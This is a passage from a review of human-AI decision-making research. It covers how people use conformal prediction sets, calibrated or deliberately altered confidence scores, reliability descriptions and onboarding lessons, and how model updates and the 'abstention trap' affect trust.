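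There is therefore no single best way to use a set for someone who wants the best average result. For someone who wants to limit the worst result, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* explains that the best way is to treat the listed answers as the only possibilities and choose the action whose worst outcome among them is least bad, which here is the second spray. This may suit a doctor who needs to avoid a dangerous treatment, but it would be too cautious for many everyday decisions.

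### What people do with sets and lists

Real users seem to use the sets in several ways. In an image-labelling experiment by a different Zhang and colleagues (2024), some participants chose a label first and then checked whether the set contained it, while others used the set to narrow down the about 1,000 possible labels, which saved a lot of work. Clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues (2022) described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

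Straitouri and Rodriguez (2023) found that people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set. This restriction prevents some mistakes, but it also rules out the right answer when the set omits it. Suppose someone diagnoses 70% of leaves correctly without help. If the sets include the correct disease 90% of the time (90% coverage), and the person picks it 85% of the time when it is listed, their accuracy rises to 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%. Sets with 99% coverage are longer, and if the person picks the correct disease only 75% of the time when it is listed, their accuracy is about 74%. Higher coverage can therefore lead to worse decisions. Because the restriction limits the user's choice, an improvement under it does not show that people would use an optional set well.

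Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) tested what probabilities add to a ranked list of answers in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*. They asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 images, choosing from six labels each time. Participants answered alone and then saw the labels ranked, with the AI's best guess first. For half of the participants, each label also had a probability and a coloured bar. The lists were not conformal sets, since they all had the same length and came with no guarantee.

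Participants got 36% of the images right before seeing the AI's ranking. Afterwards, those who saw only the ranking got 52% right and those who also saw probabilities got 57%, a significant difference. The probabilities did not significantly raise people's confidence, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. But choosing the AI's first label every time would have got 59% right. Scores also varied less among participants who saw probabilities (a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 9), as one would expect if more of them took the first label. The results don't show whether the probabilities helped people recognise when the second or third label was right.

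### Pooling the experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better (g = −0.23).

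| | Number of results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
| AI's confidence not shown | 269 | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Showing confidence made no significant difference on either measure. With confidence shown, people and AI together came closer to the performance of whichever did better alone, but gained slightly less over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to confidence displays and explanations, and more to the kind of task and how people and AI divide the work.

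The comparison is too coarse to show that confidence displays don't work. It mostly compares experiments that had a display with experiments that didn't, and the two groups also differed in their tasks, participants and models. It also counts a display as present even if the scores were inaccurate or varied too little to be useful. A stronger test would pool only experiments that randomly assigned people to see the same answers with or without well-calibrated confidence scores.

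Relative ability made a much clearer difference. Where people were better than the AI, working together beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, they did worse together than the AI did alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, people alone identified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People may also have had more chances to correct the AI on the bird photographs, which Zhang and colleagues' participants lacked.

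## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong or altered

Most of the experiments so far tried to give people accurate confidence scores, but real systems often show inaccurate ones. Language models, for example, tend to overstate their confidence, especially in their own answers, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Scores can be too high or too low, or they can be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Users can correct for either error if they know about it, so the harm depends on whether they notice and how they respond. Some researchers have deliberately altered scores to get people to make better use of good advice.

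### Confidence that points the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The suggestions came from a script presented as an AI, and ten of them were right. The researchers called eight suggestions calibrated because they were right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Another seven were miscalibrated (wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence), and the last five had medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

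The study applies these labels to single answers. A well-calibrated AI that gives ten answers 80% confidence should get about two of them wrong, but this study would call those two miscalibrated. It therefore tests discrimination (whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones) more than calibration. Over the whole session, the AI's confidence discriminated poorly. Of the 15 puzzles where it was high or low, it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one on only 8. Anyone who knew this would have ignored the AI's confidence, but participants responded to it strongly.

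The researchers also measured how strongly people resisted correct suggestions after a wrong first answer. On their index, where higher scores mean more resistance, calibrated suggestions scored 0.54 and miscalibrated ones 6.29. High-confidence suggestions scored 0.53 and low-confidence ones 5.96. The two comparisons give similar results because they use nearly the same cases, since a correct suggestion counts as calibrated only if its confidence is high. The clearest finding is that people follow confident advice more readily, whether or not it is right. They also rated it more useful, giving high-confidence suggestions 2.48 out of 4 and low-confidence ones 1.87.

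No group saw the suggestions without confidence labels, so the study can't rule out that the labels did more harm than good overall. The 18-point gap may also be partly due to the puzzles, because everyone saw the same ones in the same order. In a pilot, people working alone got only about 26% of answers right, so most of any improvement had to come from puzzles where the AI was right. A group of puzzles with more correct suggestions would therefore show a larger gain whatever its labels.

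### Confidence that is ten points off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested calibration more directly. They asked 126 people to judge, without feedback, whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third, and varied by up to 15 points around the average. In a second experiment, another 126 people were first told that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, then practiced on ten photographs with feedback.

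| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no warning | Gain in accuracy, no warning | Advice adopted, after warning and practice | Gain in accuracy, after warning and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

An error of ten points in either direction removed almost half of the benefit of the AI's advice. People working alone get about 65% of these photographs right, so a gain of 12 points would take them to about 77%, which is better than the AI's 70%. In the first experiment, most people who used an AI with inaccurate confidence thought its confidence was about right. Only 11 of the 42 people with an overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and only 12 of the 42 with an underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident.

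In the second experiment, about three-quarters of participants recognised the problem, but they did not become significantly more accurate. People with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice less often (32% of the time, down from 41%) but rejected more of its correct advice. They also came to doubt its answers, which were as accurate as before. The warning may have made this worse, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A more precise correction, such as "subtract ten points", might have worked better.

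### Learning what a score means

People may also learn from experience to correct for a wrong confidence score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots. After each one, participants saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of score over 50 trials.

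| Confidence score | Best rule for believing the AI | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people shown overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as those shown standard ones. The reversed score, where higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people got 60% or less of the last 20 trials right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The loan officer in the earlier example, who has to treat a higher score as a reason to reject seasonal workers, faces a similar problem and must also remember which applicants the reversal applies to.

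Li and Steyvers model how a person translates the AI's stated confidence, c, into a belief that the AI is right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is a person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they read a score of 50% as a 65% chance of being right, 90% as 89%, and 10% as 29%. After 50 trials with overconfident scores, b fell to −1.9 and w rose to about 2.8, so they read 50% as a 13% chance but still read 90% as near certainty.

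The model updates both numbers after each trial. If g is 1 when the AI turns out to be right and 0 when it is wrong, then

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α′ × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and α′ differ between people and depend on whether the AI was right. Suppose someone with the average starting values sees the AI get an answer wrong at 90% confidence. They had given it an 89% chance of being right, so the error, g − v, is −0.89. With the rates estimated for the overconfident group after a wrong answer (0.46 and 0.05), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. They will now read a score of 90% as an 82% chance that the AI is right, and a score of 50% as a 55% chance.

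With the reversed score, people who learned the pattern ended with an average w of −2.15, so they trusted the AI less as its confidence rose. Those who didn't learn it ended with a w close to zero. They had become blind users who no longer responded to the score, even though it was very informative.

The task was easier than most real ones. The scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Their AUROC, calculated from the experiment's settings, was above 0.99, far higher than language models usually reach. With a noisier score, each outcome would be less informative, and learning would probably take longer. Participants also made no judgement of their own about the dots, so they did not have to combine two sources of evidence.

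Above all, they learned after every trial whether the AI had been right. In ordinary use, a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice may never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feedback matters. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. On the first four, the model always argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

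Jones and colleagues varied a model's accuracy but not its stated confidence. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which they treat as no real difference. Users would need the same kind of feedback to discover that a confidence score was wrong.

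### How long confident errors affect trust

Feedback can also make people too cautious after an AI has improved. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether a simulated AI had answered each of 60 invented questions correctly. They bet up to 10 cents on each judgement, then saw the outcome. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and showed higher confidence when it was right. For some participants, after the first ten questions, the AI gave five wrong answers in a row with confidence above 70%, then returned to normal for the remaining 45.

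Those participants bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents for people who saw no such errors, and their judgements were right 78% of the time instead of 89%. After the errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Five correct answers with very low confidence lowered earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents, but reduced bets less.

A further experiment varied the number of confident errors.

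| Confident errors | Earned from question 19 onwards | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 92% | 92% | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | 188¢ | 87% | 88% | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | 193¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | 158¢ | 86% | 90% | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | 147¢ | 80% | 86% | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | 118¢ | 72% | 84% | 5.8¢ |

After five confident errors, people's judgement had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but their bets had not. The experiment was too short to show how long full recovery takes. The lower bets cost participants money, because a correct judgement won as much as a wrong one lost, and someone who is right 90% of the time earns more on average by betting more. But participants couldn't know that the confident errors were over. Their caution would have been sensible if more had followed, so the lost earnings don't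 show that they reacted unreasonably.

The distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When the AI made confident errors only in trivia or only in mathematics, average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. This wider distrust is reasonable if the same fault causes errors in both subjects, but a calibrated user would need to find out whether it does.

The AI's normal answers, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call calibrated, were underconfident. Under the experiment's settings, average confidence was about 57% while accuracy was 70%, and every answer with more than 55% confidence was right. People who saw only these answers still scored 89%, close to the 91% they would have achieved with the best possible rule, believing any answer with at least 45% confidence. The underconfidence did little harm in this experiment, where people got immediate feedback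 and the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well.

### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people give good advice too little weight, a designer could raise the displayed confidence to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with four kinds of yes-or-no question: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level. They used data from 246 people to train a model that predicts whether someone will change their answer after receiving advice, and by how much. People changed their answer or their confidence only about half the time.

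The researchers then looked for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers, according to this model. If A is the log-odds of the AI's original probability, the screen shows

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

The formula leaves the confidence score unchanged when α = 1 and β = 0. Raising only β, to 0.54, turns 70% into 80% and 90% into 94%. A higher β also raises the lowest confidence the AI can show, and the researchers found that a high β worked best. The formula doesn't change the order of the scores or which answer the AI recommends.

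About 50 new participants did each task, some with the AI's original confidence scores and some with exaggerated ones. According to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, exaggeration raised final accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, depending on the task. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on the paintings task and 1.7 on the cities task. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries.

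The AI was more accurate than its users on every task, by 26 points for paintings and 5 for sarcasm, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. The "AI" was the average of earlier participants' answers. Averaging tends to pull probabilities towards 50%, and the original scores differed from the AI's accuracy by about 7 points on average, so some of the exaggeration may have corrected scores that were too low.

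Exaggerating an AI's confidence can do harm when users know more than the AI. Suppose a person changes their answer only if the AI's displayed confidence is at least 80%, and that an AI with 70% confidence disagrees with them on 100 yes-or-no questions. If the AI is right on 70 of these, displaying 80% raises the person's score from 30 to 70. But an expert might be right on 60 of the 100, because the AI's 70% is an average that includes questions on which the two agree. Displaying 80% would then lower the expert's score from 60 to 40. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test experts.

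### Adjusting for how people perceive probabilities

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, took their adjustment from an existing theory of choice. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula for the weight given to a probability p is

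weight(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an earlier estimate for Americans, people treat 90% as if it were 79% and 10% as if it were 17%. Nizri and colleagues inverted the formula to find the number to display so that people would perceive the true probability. An 80% chance then appears as roughly 90%, and a 10% chance as about 5%.

In the test, 150 people saw a rain forecast and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, while 175 decided whether to approve loans. Different groups saw the original scores, calibrated scores, or an adjusted version of either. A fifth group saw adjusted scores followed by random outcomes. Everyone saw the outcome after each of 20 decisions.

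Calibration alone made little difference to how closely people's decisions followed the displayed probabilities, although it reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Decisions followed the predictions most closely when the scores were both calibrated and adjusted. The difference from each alternative was significant, except for the adjusted but uncalibrated scores for loans. Reported trust was about the same for every version with real outcomes.

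A stronger correlation doesn't mean people made better decisions. The rain task had no correct answers, and the researchers did not compare how much money each group made in the loan task. The adjustment also spreads the displayed probabilities further apart, which can strengthen a correlation even if people respond to each number as before. The group with random outcomes saw equally spread-out numbers and had a weaker correlation, but those people were learning that the forecasts were useless, so the comparison doesn't rule out the wider spread as the cause of the stronger correlation.

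### Whether designers should alter scores

The argument for altering confidence scores is that they are shown to help people decide well, and an accurate score doesn't do that if people misuse it. James Zou, a researcher on the exaggeration study, argues in the Stanford HAI article that developers should optimise AI for how well people perform with it. He accepts that an overconfident AI could lead someone into a mistake, but notes that people also make mistakes by ignoring cautious advice. In his team's experiments, exaggeration prevented more mistakes than it caused.

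The objection to this method is that it shows users a false number. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that it can mislead users and say it is not ready for practical use. A false number does the most harm to people who treat it as a real probability. Suppose a couple would move their wedding indoors if the chance of rain were above 7%. If the real chance is 10% but the adjusted forecast shows 5%, they will stay outside. The number would also be wrong for anyone who used it in a calculation or passed it on. Li and colleagues add that companies could use the same technique to steer people into choices that harm them, and call for an industry standard on whether to allow it.

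Fregosi and colleagues argue that their results count against exaggerating confidence, because misleading confidence made people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. This is weak evidence, because exaggeration keeps scores in their original order, whereas many of the puzzle labels showed high confidence in wrong advice or low confidence in correct advice. The photograph experiment is more relevant, since overstating confidence by ten points there reduced the gain in accuracy from 11.9 points to 7.2. The AI in that experiment was only about 5 points more accurate than people working alone, so following it more often helped less than it did with paintings. Whether exaggeration helps seems to depend on how much better the AI is than its users, and a designer may not know this for each user.

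The benefit of exaggerating confidence may also disappear as people adapt. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback and did not study changes over time. In the dots experiment, people with feedback learned within 50 trials to discount an overconfident score. If users learn that "80%" means 70%, they will return to underusing the advice, and the designer will have to exaggerate further. Before they adapt, they will see more wrong answers with high confidence. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' game, such answers lowered users' bets for the rest of the session. Without feedback the benefit may last longer, but users cannot discover that the scores are false.

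Altered scores can also change how people judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that users' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's displayed confidence. People who were already overconfident but less confident than the AI therefore became worse at judging their own accuracy, and exaggerating the AI's confidence would put more people in that position. Understating it may have the opposite effect. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices practised identifying cancerous blood cells with an AI that was 94% accurate. One group saw its original, underconfident probabilities, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only its answers. When they later worked without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated, mainly because they gave fewer extreme probabilities. Accuracy improved about equally in all three groups.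 The best display for teaching people to judge their own uncertainty may therefore differ from the best one for getting them to follow good advice.

Two methods described earlier, the simplified message for loan specialists and multicalibration, can change behaviour without displaying false numbers. Designers could also exaggerate confidence scores openly and tell users how to convert them back. No experiment described here tested that, but in the photograph experiments people adopted 70% of an overconfident AI's advice without a warning and 46% after a warning and practice with feedback. They adopted 59% of a well-calibrated AI's advice under the same conditions, so disclosure might cancel the benefit of exaggeration and leave users more sceptical than accurate scores would.

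## Showing or learning where a model is reliable

A confidence score describes one answer, so users need a new score for every question. Users who know which kinds of task suit a model can manage without these scores. The farmer in the wheat example needs to know only where the model's three measurements lie. This knowledge is a *reliability map*, which developers can show to users or users can build themselves by trying the model and checking its answers.

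Most models' known data points are harder to display than three wheat measurements. Users can't look through the thousands of photographs used to train an image classifier, so researchers have tested summaries such as warnings about where the model is weak, lessons with examples, and scores for how similar a case is to the training data.

### Warnings about types of case

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short descriptions of how accurate a model is on a certain type of case. Each of the 225 participants classified 30 hotel reviews (as real or fake), 30 satellite images or 30 photographs of birds. For each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw answers from an AI that was supposedly 90% accurate, and a third saw the same answers with a description beside ten of them.

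The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it made most of its mistakes in two weak groups. The AI got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in the other. For reviews, the weak groups were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two similar species of wren and two of woodpecker. The description might state that the model was 20% accurate for this type of review, or that it confused these two species 80% of the time.

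People who saw the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and the birds. They did no better on the satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90% right. They were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw only the AI's answers, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the descriptions. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

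The description helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People working alone could often tell the two species apart, but those who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse. Those who also saw the description did about as well as people working alone.

The descriptions made no significant difference on the weak groups of reviews, though they could have helped. On a yes-or-no question, if an answer is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answers in both weak groups and followed the rest would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 right. The AI got 22, and participants scored lower than that. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong. Unlike a second look at a woodpecker, rereading a review often can't settle the question.

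These descriptions are like telling the farmer that the wheat model is often wrong between 40 and 70 kilograms. They mark only the gaps that developers have already found, and they don't show the known points. Developers can't always fix the gaps instead, because the right training data may be hard to get and fixing one weakness can create another.

### Lessons before people start

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find such areas automatically and teach them to users. Their program starts with records of people doing a task with and without the AI. It places similar cases close together in a mathematical space, then searches for neighbourhoods where people should rely on the AI more or less than they do.

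A language model then describes each neighbourhood in words, and the program looks for cases that the description gets wrong. For one set of road images, the first description mentioned highways at night in various weather. The program found a night-time image of a busy city street that matched this description but was outside the neighbourhood, and the language model eventually added that the road had to be uncongested.

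Each lesson begins with an example from one neighbourhood. The learner answers and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the neighbourhood's description, how accurate people and the AI are there, and advice to use or ignore the AI. They can also browse other examples. A lesson comes closer than a warning to showing the known data points, because it includes actual cases and how the AI performs on similar ones.

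The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks: spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions. About 50 people took part in each condition. Some participants, including some who had not had the lessons, saw the program's advice beside each new case.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
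| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI and advice on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, after lessons, and advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4% | Not tested |

On traffic lights, only the full lessons made people significantly more accurate than AI help alone. Some of this gain may have come from practice. The group in the last row answered examples and got feedback, but saw no neighbourhood descriptions. It scored 2.2 points lower than the group with full lessons, but that difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the descriptions helped.

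Everyone who used the AI had also read a card listing its accuracy on different types of image, so the 5.4-point gain is what the lessons added to a written summary. The card was hard to use because it listed accuracy as 86% on images with no traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four, and participants were trying to find out whether there were any. Information about where a model is reliable is useful only if people can tell which category a case belongs to without knowing the answer.

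On the exam questions, the lessons had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone and its explanations often showed when it was unsure. Advice on each case, without lessons, lowered accuracy by 5 points, though this drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. It also added about 6 seconds per question.

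In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe the AI's weak and strong areas themselves. Only half did so accurately, and those people made significantly better use of the AI. Because of that result, the researchers later generated the descriptions automatically.

### Scores for how familiar a case is

Ventura and colleagues showed a *reliability score* beside each AI assessment of a skin lesion. Of the displays in these studies, this score comes closest to an uncertainty band around known points. To calculate it, a program compares how the neural network processes the new image with how it processed similar training images. A low score means that the image is unlike what the model was trained on, even if the model gives a decisive answer. In one case, the AI's melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11. Participants saw the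 reliability score but not the training images used to calculate it, as if the farmer saw the width of the band without the three measurements.

Every participant saw this score, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The researchers varied the introduction instead. One group saw no examples of the AI's output. Three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

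The warning had a small effect. The researchers compared participants' average trust across 15 cases with six measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy. On three of the six, the match differed significantly between the warned group and the group that saw no examples. The type of introduction explained about 3% of the variation in this match, while the particular set of cases people saw explained about 31%. A large effect would have been surprising, because people who are told that a model is fragile still don't know which of its answers to doubt.

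Ventura and colleagues also expected trust to become better calibrated with experience, but found no sign of this. However, participants never learned which assessments were correct, and the researchers could not reliably estimate how calibration changed from case to case. The study therefore provides little evidence about what people could learn with feedback.

General-purpose models would need a broader map. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, who work at Google DeepMind, propose showing users a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses compared with people's. For each skill, the profile gives

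z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47. Extreme values are capped, for instance at 3, so that one superhuman skill does not distort the profile.

A comparison with people could help users decide which tasks to keep for themselves, which a confidence score alone can't do. But users who are much better or worse than average would need to adjust the comparison, and a score for all of visual reasoning is much less specific than the known points near a particular question. Morris and colleagues have not tested the profiles on users, and they acknowledge that the information might confuse people.

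### How fast users can learn the map

People who are not shown a map have to check the model's answers and generalise from what they find. Gans models an ideal learner who does this. After each check, the learner gets a noisy measurement of the model's error on that task and updates their beliefs about similar tasks. They always check next where they are least sure. Their remaining uncertainty after t checks, m, is the variance of their belief about the model's error on the task they know least about. Gans proves that

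m ≤ 4s²γ / (t − t₀)

Here s² is the noise in a single check, and t₀ is the number of checks needed to bring m down to s² or below. The *information gain*, γ, is the most that could be learned about the whole map from t well-chosen checks. Uncertainty therefore falls roughly in proportion to γ/t.

If γ hardly grew, doubling the number of checks, t, would halve the bound. In practice γ grows with t, because each check in a varied set of tasks adds information that the earlier ones did not. For maps with a Matérn kernel, a standard family, γ grows at most in proportion to t^(d/(2ν + d)), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of ways in which tasks vary and ν is higher when reliability changes more smoothly from one task to the next. At that maximum rate, halving the bound takes 2^((2ν + d)/(2ν)) times as many checks.

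| Ways in which tasks vary | Rough map (ν = 0.5) | Smoother map (ν = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many checks | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 9 | 1,024 times | 16 times |

This result fits the experience that people quickly learn when to trust an AI on a narrow, repetitive job but struggle with open-ended work. Gans calls it a speed limit, but the formula is an upper limit on the learner's remaining uncertainty. It guarantees that a careful learner will do at least this well, but leaves open whether anyone could learn faster.

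Counting the kinds of task gives a better argument that learning must be slow. If tasks differ in two ways, such as topic and length, with four categories of each, there are 16 kinds. If they differ in six ways, there are 4,096. When accuracy on one kind is no guide to accuracy on the others, the user has to check every kind. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 60 checks per kind, or nearly 1,000 for all 16.

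Real learners also lack some of the ideal learner's advantages. They may be unable to risk deliberately testing the model on tasks where it might fail badly, and they may be wrong about which tasks are similar. In Gans's model, learners generalize from each result according to their own idea of similarity, so someone who wrongly treats all legal questions as alike will soon be certain but wrong about the model's reliability. This risk seems real, since in the exam by Kelly and colleagues, failing one question only weakly predicted failing a close variant.

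Unlike the wheat farmer, users can often turn a task into one the model handles more reliably, for example by rewording the request, adding context or splitting the job into steps. Gans counts this as part of mastering a system, along with knowing when not to use it.

### The abstention trap

Users who avoid a model's weak areas may never discover that those areas have improved. Suppose a law firm uses an AI to translate contracts into French, but stopped using it for Finnish after some serious mistakes. A new version translates Finnish well. The staff check only the French translations, so they see no reason to try Finnish again. Gans calls this the *abstention trap*.

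His users rely on the AI for a task only if their estimate of its error, plus a safety margin that grows with their uncertainty, is below their tolerance. He also assumes that they get feedback only on tasks they give to the AI, and that each result changes their beliefs only about sufficiently similar tasks. He proves that, under these assumptions, an improvement on tasks too different from those they have given the AI is worth nothing to them until they try it on such tasks.

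Improvements closer to familiar tasks can spread. After a check on one task, the estimate for another changes by

covariance / (variance + noise) × (measured error − expected error)

The variance is the user's uncertainty about the checked task, and the covariance measures how closely they think the two tasks are related. Suppose the firm tolerates an error of 1 and uses a safety margin of one standard deviation. It expects an error of 0.7 in French and 1.0 in Italian, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding the margin gives 0.9 for French and 1.2 for Italian, so only French is acceptable. A check of the new version then finds an error of only 0.3 in French.

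If the covariance is 0.03 and the noise is 0.02, the estimate for Italian changes by 0.03 / (0.04 + 0.02) × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.2. This lowers the estimate to 0.8 and its standard deviation to 0.16. The estimate plus the margin is now below the firm's tolerance, so the staff start using the AI for Italian. If they consider Finnish unrelated to French, the covariance is zero, so the estimate for Finnish doesn't change and they keep avoiding the AI for Finnish.

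Users therefore respond fastest to improvements near the edge of what they already use the AI for. For improvements further away, Gans recommends that developers publish clear evidence of them or display the model's reliability. Users can also escape the trap by testing the AI on old work they already have the answer to, such as a Finnish contract that a person has translated. Isolated users find it hardest to escape, because others can hear from a colleague or read in the news about improvements they haven't seen.

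### When an update moves the errors

Gans assumes that an update never makes a model worse at anything. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when an update does. In the paper's example, a doctor has learned to trust a 95% accurate AI with elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts it where it is least reliable.

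The researchers tested this with an online game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern; for example, it might always be wrong about blue squares. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also do the work themselves, which earned nothing. A blind user, who accepts every judgement, would average 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. A player who knew which objects to avoid would average 3.2 cents.

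Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, for example by limiting them to small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, it introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. The players who faced new errors had to learn a new pattern, so they then earned less than players whose AI had not improved at all, while those whose update only removed errors earned more.

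To see how large the loss can be, suppose a player has learned to avoid the 20% of objects that Marvin used to get wrong, and the new errors, 15% of all objects, all lie elsewhere. Out of 100 objects, the player now accepts 65 correct judgements and 15 wrong ones. Average earnings fall from 3.2 cents to (65 × 4 − 15 × 16) / 100 = 0.2 cents, although Marvin is more accurate than before.

The first group's gain may have come mostly from players who had never fully learned where Marvin failed, rather than from players who escaped the abstention trap. A player who avoided every blue square would have gained nothing from the update until they tried a large one. Discovering that large blue squares were now safe would then have added only 0.2 cents per object, while a player who accepted everything would have gained 1 cent without learning anything.

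Updating a real model can greatly change which cases it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The new models were better in all six comparisons, but they kept only 40% to 76% of the old models' correct answers. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so a typical update probably loses fewer correct answers.

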